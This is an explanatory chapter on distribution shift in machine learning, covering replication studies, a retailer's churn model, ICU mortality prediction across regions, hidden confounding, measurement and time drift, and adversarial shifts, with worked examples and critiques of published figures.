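A designer who knew how much populations usually differ could choose an uncertainty set of a realistic size. Replication projects in psychology are well suited to measuring these differences because many laboratories run the same experiment on different people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, used two such projects to test how well a result from one site predicts the result at another.

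### The same experiments at 65 sites

The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. The Pipeline project studied moral judgement in 29 populations. Its organisers invited laboratories with access to people for whom the organisers expected the original findings to hold. Many Labs 1 repeated well-known findings at 36 sites, whose laboratories volunteered. One finding is that people choose differently depending on whether a question presents the same options as gains or losses. Most of the studies randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. The treatment effect is the difference between the average outcomes in the two conditions.

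For each hypothesis and every pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used the results at one site (the source) to predict the effect at the other (the target). The only target data they used for prediction were recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Each method was meant to produce a 95% prediction interval, a range that contains the target's estimate 95% of the time.

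| Method | Assumption | How often the interval contained the target's result |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | The two populations are the same | Too rarely |
| Reweighting by recorded characteristics | Only X-shift occurs | Too rarely, and sometimes less often than with no adjustment |
| Worst case over a KL ball | Y\|X-shift stays within a radius fitted to the data | Often enough, but the intervals were very wide |
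| Bound based on X-shift | Y\|X-shift is no stronger than X-shift | Often enough for most hypotheses, with much narrower intervals than the KL ball |

Reweighting often failed to bring the source's estimate closer to the target's. It could do worse than no adjustment because it treats the remaining difference as sampling error, which makes the intervals too narrow.

The KL ball surrounds the reweighted source distribution, so it allows for the Y|X-shift that reweighting does not remove. Jin and colleagues set its radius at the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences between all pairs of sites. This calculation requires the targets' outcomes, which a designer would not have before deployment. The ball contained nearly every target because its radius was based on those outcomes, but the intervals were still too wide to be of much use.

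### Two kinds of shift on one scale

Earlier studies concluded that Y|X-shift is the larger problem. For example, Jin and colleagues report that in welfare-to-work experiments, changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. They reached a different conclusion in their own comparison because they measured the strength of each shift separately from its effect on the result.

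Let $\phi$ be a number computed for each participant whose average is the treatment effect. If half the participants receive the treatment, $\phi$ is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. Let $\phi_P(X)$ be the average of $\phi$ at the source among people with characteristics $X$. The difference in effects between target $Q$ and source $P$ is then

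$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_P(X)]}_{\text{X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]}_{\text{Y|X-shift}}.$$

Each term depends on how far the distribution moved and how much $\phi$ varies with whatever changed. Suppose $\phi$ has a standard deviation of 1 and recorded characteristics explain 4% of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rest 0.98. An X-shift that moves the explained part by 0.2 of its standard deviation changes the effect by 0.04. A Y|X-shift half as strong, which moves the rest by 0.1 of its standard deviation, changes the effect by 0.098, more than twice as much, because the recorded characteristics explain so little of the variance.

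To measure strength alone, Jin and colleagues divide the Y|X term by its standard deviation. Doing the same for the X term would be unstable, because its standard deviation can be close to zero. They use the typical change in the $L$ characteristics themselves:

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_l]-\mathbb{E}_P[X_l])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_l)}}.$$

This formula is for uncorrelated characteristics. If average age differs by 0.14 standard deviations and average education by 0.02, $t_X$ is 0.1.

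On this scale, Y|X-shift was weaker than X-shift for most pairs of sites, and the two tended to rise together. For instance, both were usually larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. A researcher who can measure only X-shift can therefore use it to estimate how strong the Y|X-shift might be.

The interval is the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X$ times the standard deviation of $\phi-\phi_P(X)$. With an estimate of 0.30, a $t_X$ of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50. When results for other hypotheses were available from the same sites, Jin and colleagues used them to estimate the usual ratio between the two shifts. The resulting intervals contained close to 95% of the results and were almost as narrow as those based on the true ratios.

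This is consistent with the finding by Liu and colleagues that Y|X-shift caused most of the lost accuracy when models moved between places. They measured each shift's contribution to the loss, and that contribution can be large even when the shift is weak.

### Many small changes instead of an adversary

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. They divide all possible participants into $M$ equally common groups by recorded and unrecorded characteristics. They then create a new site by multiplying each group's share by an independent random number and rescaling the shares to add up to one. The random numbers represent the many small accidents that make one laboratory's participants differ from another's. The random assignment to treatment stays the same.

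A chi-square ball can have the right radius and still give a far too pessimistic worst case. Suppose there are 25 groups, and each group's share is multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel out, so the average of any characteristic typically moves by about 0.1 standard deviations. An adversary could instead choose 1.5 for the groups with high values and 0.5 for the rest, moving the average by up to 0.5 standard deviations. Both changes have a chi-square divergence of about 0.125, so a ball that contains one also contains the other. With 400 groups, the random change falls to about 0.025 standard deviations, while the adversary can still achieve 0.5.

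For a quantity $\psi$ and samples of $n_P$ and $n_Q$ people, the model implies that the difference between the two sample averages is approximately normal with variance

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_Q}\right)\mathrm{Var}(\psi)+\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid X,U]\right),$$

where $U$ stands for the unrecorded characteristics and $\delta$ for the strength of the shift. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. The second does not shrink.

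A recorded characteristic is fixed by $X$, so the shift affects all of its variance. But part of the variance of $\phi$ comes from random assignment to treatment, which is the same at every site, so the standardised Y|X-shift tends to be smaller. With $\delta=0.1$ and 400 people at each site, a recorded characteristic typically shifts by $\sqrt{0.005+0.01}\approx0.12$ standard deviations. If half the variance of $\phi-\phi_P(X)$ comes from random assignment, $\phi-\phi_P(X)$ typically shifts by $\sqrt{0.005+0.005}=0.1$ standard deviations.

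The simple bound's good coverage is mainly an empirical finding about these two projects, because the model alone does not guarantee that the bound holds for 95% of pairs. With many uncorrelated characteristics, the model implies that the ratio of Y|X-shift to X-shift is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of at most 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the bound holds for only 68% of pairs. Coverage reaches 95% only if the standard deviation is about 0.51 or less.

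The study partly supports the closeness assumption, because the shifts were limited in size and past shifts helped to predict new ones. It also weakens the case for planning for the worst distribution in a ball, because the shifts between real sites were not adversarial. Jin and colleagues predicted treatment effects rather than a model's errors, but risk is also an average, so the same reasoning might apply to it. If a model's losses had a standard deviation of 0.4, a random shift with $\delta=0.1$ would typically change its risk by about 0.04. This would need to be tested on prediction models before a designer could rely on it.

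### When somebody chooses the change

The laboratories in both projects tried to copy one another. Jin and colleagues do not expect the random-shift model to hold if one site recruits students and another middle-aged people, or if researchers change the experimental materials.

They repeated the analysis on a third collection, in which researchers deliberately chose 13 different panels of participants to test four hypotheses. X-shift was again larger than Y|X-shift for most pairs, this time by a much wider margin, so intervals based on the simple bound were wider than necessary. They attribute the wider margin to the researchers having varied the characteristics they could see, while the hidden ones changed mostly by accident.

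The opposite case, in which researchers recruit people so that age, gender and education match exactly at every site, is more dangerous. Then $t_X$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though unrecorded characteristics may still differ. Jin and colleagues accept that this situation may need a worst-case analysis with an assumed limit on the shift. The choice between a random and a worst-case model therefore depends on how the shift arises.

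### A customer model that lost accuracy

Companies often change their own data on purpose. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, by Duan, Yang and colleagues, describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The model used 368 variables from each customer's first 30 days.

The retailer built the model in September 2013. It had to wait a year to see whether a customer came back, so the training data covered only people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, which amounts to a 67% discount on three items. No earlier offer had exceeded 20%. The retailer then applied the model to people who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014.

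Duan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen customer who leaves than to a randomly chosen customer who stays. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Before the promotion | After the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.676 |
| XGBoost | 0.736 | 0.686 |

They describe this as a fall of about 7%, but the neural network's advantage over chance fell by 23%, from 0.229 to 0.176.

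Both kinds of shift seem to have occurred. In a two-dimensional plot of the customers' variables, the earlier and later customers hardly overlap, although such plots can exaggerate differences. Duan and colleagues trained a second model on the later customers and compared how the two models used each variable. Large discounts offered by email were associated with a higher risk of leaving in the earlier data and a lower risk in the later data.

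The promotion may not be the whole explanation. In a month-by-month test, ordinary training scored 0.733 on customers from September 2013, as good as its score before the promotion began almost a year earlier. The score fell to 0.631 for October and stayed between 0.617 and 0.668 through February. The training data contained nobody who first bought in October, November or December, so holiday shoppers may account for part of the fall. But they cannot account for the low scores in January and February, which the training data did include. The retailer also began to use its model in October 2013, and its decisions about which customers to try to keep could have changed who left. The published results do not separate these causes.

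Duan and colleagues tried several robust methods on the same customers. Average AUROC over the six months was 0.659 for ordinary training, 0.662 for IRM, 0.670 for group DRO and 0.689 for their own form of DRO. Their method's uncertainty set has separate limits for two kinds of change. The first changes an example's features but keeps its label fixed. The second favours examples that a model trained on a different environment would get right, so training concentrates on cases where the environments disagree about the label.

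This method beat ordinary training in every month, but an ordinary XGBoost model had scored 0.686 in the first comparison. Scores from the two comparisons may not be strictly comparable, since the ordinary neural network scored 0.676 in the first and 0.659 in the monthly one. But changing the type of model may have helped about as much as changing the uncertainty set, as it did in the benchmarks in the previous section.

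The designers chose the size of the set by holding out one training environment at a time. These tests could not measure how much the promotion would change, because all the training customers came from before it. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may degrade, as ordinary training does, when the deployment shift exceeds the differences between training environments.

Neither a reweighting ball around the old customers nor mixtures of the earlier months could have covered an offer that none of those customers had received. A large enough Wasserstein ball that allowed both discounts and labels to change might have covered it. The retailer knew about the promotion eleven months before it built the model, so it could have used a narrower set in which even the direction of the discounts' effect was uncertain, while other relations stayed closer to the old data.

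### New populations

A hospital may use a model developed elsewhere because privacy rules or scattered records prevent it from training its own. Duan and colleagues list differences in patients, treatment protocols and hospital procedures as reasons such a model may predict readmissions badly.

They studied a related problem using data from about 8,000 intensive-care patients in four regions of the United States. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. They tested it on each region in turn, after training it on the other three.

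| Method | West | South | Northeast | Midwest | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Group DRO | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| DRO with both kinds of shift | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.890 | 0.908 | 0.914 |

Group DRO's set contains mixtures of the three training regions. The broader set also allows features to shift and labels to differ, and using it helped much more. This fits the idea that a new region is not simply a mixture of the others, but the study did not measure whether the fourth region was inside either set. It also did not report a score for new patients from the training regions, so we cannot tell how much accuracy fell in the new region. The study used existing records, and no hospital used the predictions to treat patients.

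The right set of environments depends on how the new population differs from the training data. If a hospital has more elderly patients but treats them as other hospitals do, a ball that reweights only the inputs or a mixture of age groups can cover the change. If its protocols also differ, the set must allow the relation between the records and the outcome to change. If it has patients of a kind that never appeared in training, the set must extend outside the training support.

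### Unrecorded variables

The relation between inputs and outcome can change because a missing variable affects both, which is called hidden confounding. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounding explains why ordinary training so often matches robust methods.

In an invented example, higher doses of a drug help patients, but hospitals with sicker patients prescribe higher doses. Every patient in a hospital has the same severity of illness $U$, which nobody records. The dose is $X=U+v$, where $v$ varies between patients with mean 0 and variance 1, and the recovery score is $Y=X-2U$. Within any hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the recovery score by one.

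Suppose the severity is 0 in one training hospital and 10 in another. The best single line through the pooled data has a slope of about −0.92, because the hospital with the higher doses has the worse recoveries. The line's mean squared error is 3.8 in both hospitals, so ERM and group DRO both fit this line, which makes the drug look harmful. In a third hospital with a severity of 20, the error rises to 5.0. A model that also receives each hospital's average dose can learn that recovery equals the dose minus twice that average, which is exact in all three hospitals.

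Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which IRM, REx and group DRO all learned the wrong direction. Giving the model summary statistics for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a variable related to the hidden cause improved predictions further. This approach needs a batch of inputs from the new environment, but not their outcomes.

Reddy and colleagues also looked for signs of hidden confounding in eight of the TableShift datasets. They measured how much information the environment gives about the inputs, about the outcome, and about each of these when the other is known. All four measures were above zero in every dataset, which they take as evidence of hidden confounding. But a change in state rules could also produce a Y|X-shift, by affecting who receives food stamps without affecting the recorded characteristics of households. The measures show that the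 data shifted but do not identify the cause. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders, which gives plausible candidates but no measurements.

Their figures for Y|X-shift also seem to be too high. They lie between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets, but the outcomes are all yes or no, and nothing can give more than one bit of information about such an outcome. The four measures must also satisfy

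$$I(Y;E\mid X)=I(X;E\mid Y)+I(Y;E)-I(X;E),$$

where $E$ is the environment and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For hospital readmission, the right-hand side is $0.107+0.068-0.097=0.078$, while the reported value for the left-hand side is 2.032. If the other three measures are accurate, Y|X-shift ranges from about 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. It is then smaller than X-shift in five of the eight datasets, although the reported figures make it larger in all eight.

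One of their theorems also needs a stronger assumption. According to the theorem, a model's predictions under hidden confounding are informative only to the extent that its features predict outcomes within each environment, minus whatever the final prediction loses. Suppose nearly all patients in one hospital have high blood pressure and die, while nearly all patients in another have low blood pressure and survive. Blood pressure then predicts very little within either hospital but a great deal in the pooled data. The proof relies on two inequalities, one of which fails in this example.

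The accuracy results do not depend on that theorem. Over the eight datasets, with randomly chosen settings, average accuracy in new environments was 77.0% for XGBoost, 73.3% for an ordinary neural network and 72.3% for group DRO. XGBoost scored 69.9% when it used only variables that the researchers considered clear causes of the outcome. Variables that do not cause the outcome can still help, perhaps because they carry information about missing variables.

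A joint reweighting ball can include some shifts in a hidden variable, and so can the input-only ball of Duchi and colleagues if the designer raises its setting for unrecorded variables. Neither gives the model the hidden variable's value in a new place, which requires recording another variable, such as English ability in the Puerto Rico case.

### Changed measurement

Sometimes the people stay the same but their records change. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory switches from reporting blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so a reading of 90 becomes 5. A Wasserstein ball would need a radius of about 85 to cover this change for a typical patient. That ball would also contain populations with dangerously high or low blood sugar, so the robust model might learn to ignore the test.

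A set with a few parameters suits this problem better. The designer can let every reading be multiplied by one unknown number and increased by another, within limits that laboratory staff consider possible. All patients' readings then change together, as they would in practice. If the change of units is known, converting the readings removes the shift, and robust training is unnecessary. A Wasserstein ball is more useful for small, irregular errors, such as slight differences between scanners.

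A field that staff stop filling in is harder to represent. If some training records already lack that field, those records can form a group that represents the change. Otherwise, the designer has to create such records by deleting values. Duan and colleagues recommend this kind of masking as a stress test before deployment.

### Passing time

A model's training data age even when nobody deliberately changes anything. The newest customers in the retailer's training data first bought in September 2012, but the retailer applied the model to customers who first bought as late as February 2014, 17 months later.

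If we know how fast the data change, we can estimate how long a ball of a given radius will contain the deployment distribution. Suppose the distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 each month. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius 0.1 contains it for at least five months, ignoring sampling error. After a year the distance could be as large as 0.24. But if the average reading shifts by 0.02 each month in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical total after a year is $0.02\times\sqrt{12}\approx0.07$. A trend can therefore move the distribution out of the ball much sooner than random shifts of the same monthly size.

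Past periods can also serve as groups, but mixtures of them do not extend a trend into the future. REx can extend it by giving older periods negative weights, if the trend continues. New topics on social media are a different problem because they introduce words and meanings that older posts did not contain. Duan and colleagues also suggest that a sentiment model trained on 2022 posts may fail on newer ones because generative AI has changed how people write.

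Regular checks can show when a model needs retraining. One suggested check is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, the proxy A-distance is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The retailer could have computed this distance 30 days after a customer's first purchase, instead of waiting a year for the outcome. But the check cannot detect a pure Y|X-shift, and it reacts to harmless changes in the inputs.

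### People who react to the model

Acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes. Suppose a retailer's model correctly predicts that 80% of a group of customers will leave without intervention. The retailer sends them all an offer, which persuades half of those who would have left to stay. Only 40% leave, so the prediction looks far too high, even though it was correct and useful.

Retraining can make this worse. A new model trained on these customers predicts a 40% risk, which the retailer may consider too low to justify an offer. Without the offer, 80% again leave. Each model's predictions fit its training data but become wrong once the retailer acts on them.

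This is a Y|X-shift that depends on the model, so the uncertainty set should depend on it too:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}(\theta)}R_e(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(\theta)$ contains the environments that could result from deploying model $\theta$. A fixed set also works if it includes every environment the candidate models could produce. In the example, the share of leavers in such a set would range from 40% to 80%.

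However, a robust prediction over that set may not be what the retailer needs. With squared error, DRO predicts a risk of 50%, because its expected error is then the same whatever the true share. Minimising worst-case regret instead gives 60%, the midpoint of the range. To decide whether to send an offer, the retailer needs to know that 80% would leave without one and 40% with one. It can learn this by withholding the offer from a few randomly chosen customers.

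People may also change their own behaviour to get a better score. If a lender's model rewards applicants for having several bank accounts, some will open more accounts without becoming more likely to repay. A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels can represent this if its distance measure reflects how hard each variable is for applicants to change. Opening an account should count as a short move and changing ten years of repayment history as a very long one.

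### Attackers

An attacker looks for the changes that do the most harm, so the worst case is a much better model of attackers than of ordinary differences between sites. A type-∞ Wasserstein ball suits an attacker who can alter every input, but only slightly. A contamination set suits an attacker who controls a small share of the data and can change it completely.

A low average risk can hide a successful attack. If 1% of network traffic is malicious and a detector misses all of it, its error rate may still be only 1%. The designer should therefore treat attacks as a separate group, whose risk counts in full however rare they are.

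Robust optimisation over a Wasserstein ball works only for attacks that resemble known ones. Duan and colleagues point out that a zero-day attack, which exploits a previously unknown weakness, has no examples in the training data. The ball includes such an attack only if it is close to the training traffic by the chosen distance.

Attackers can also defeat the method of Jin and colleagues by making malicious traffic look as ordinary as possible. The measured X-shift then stays small even though the relation between traffic and danger changes completely.
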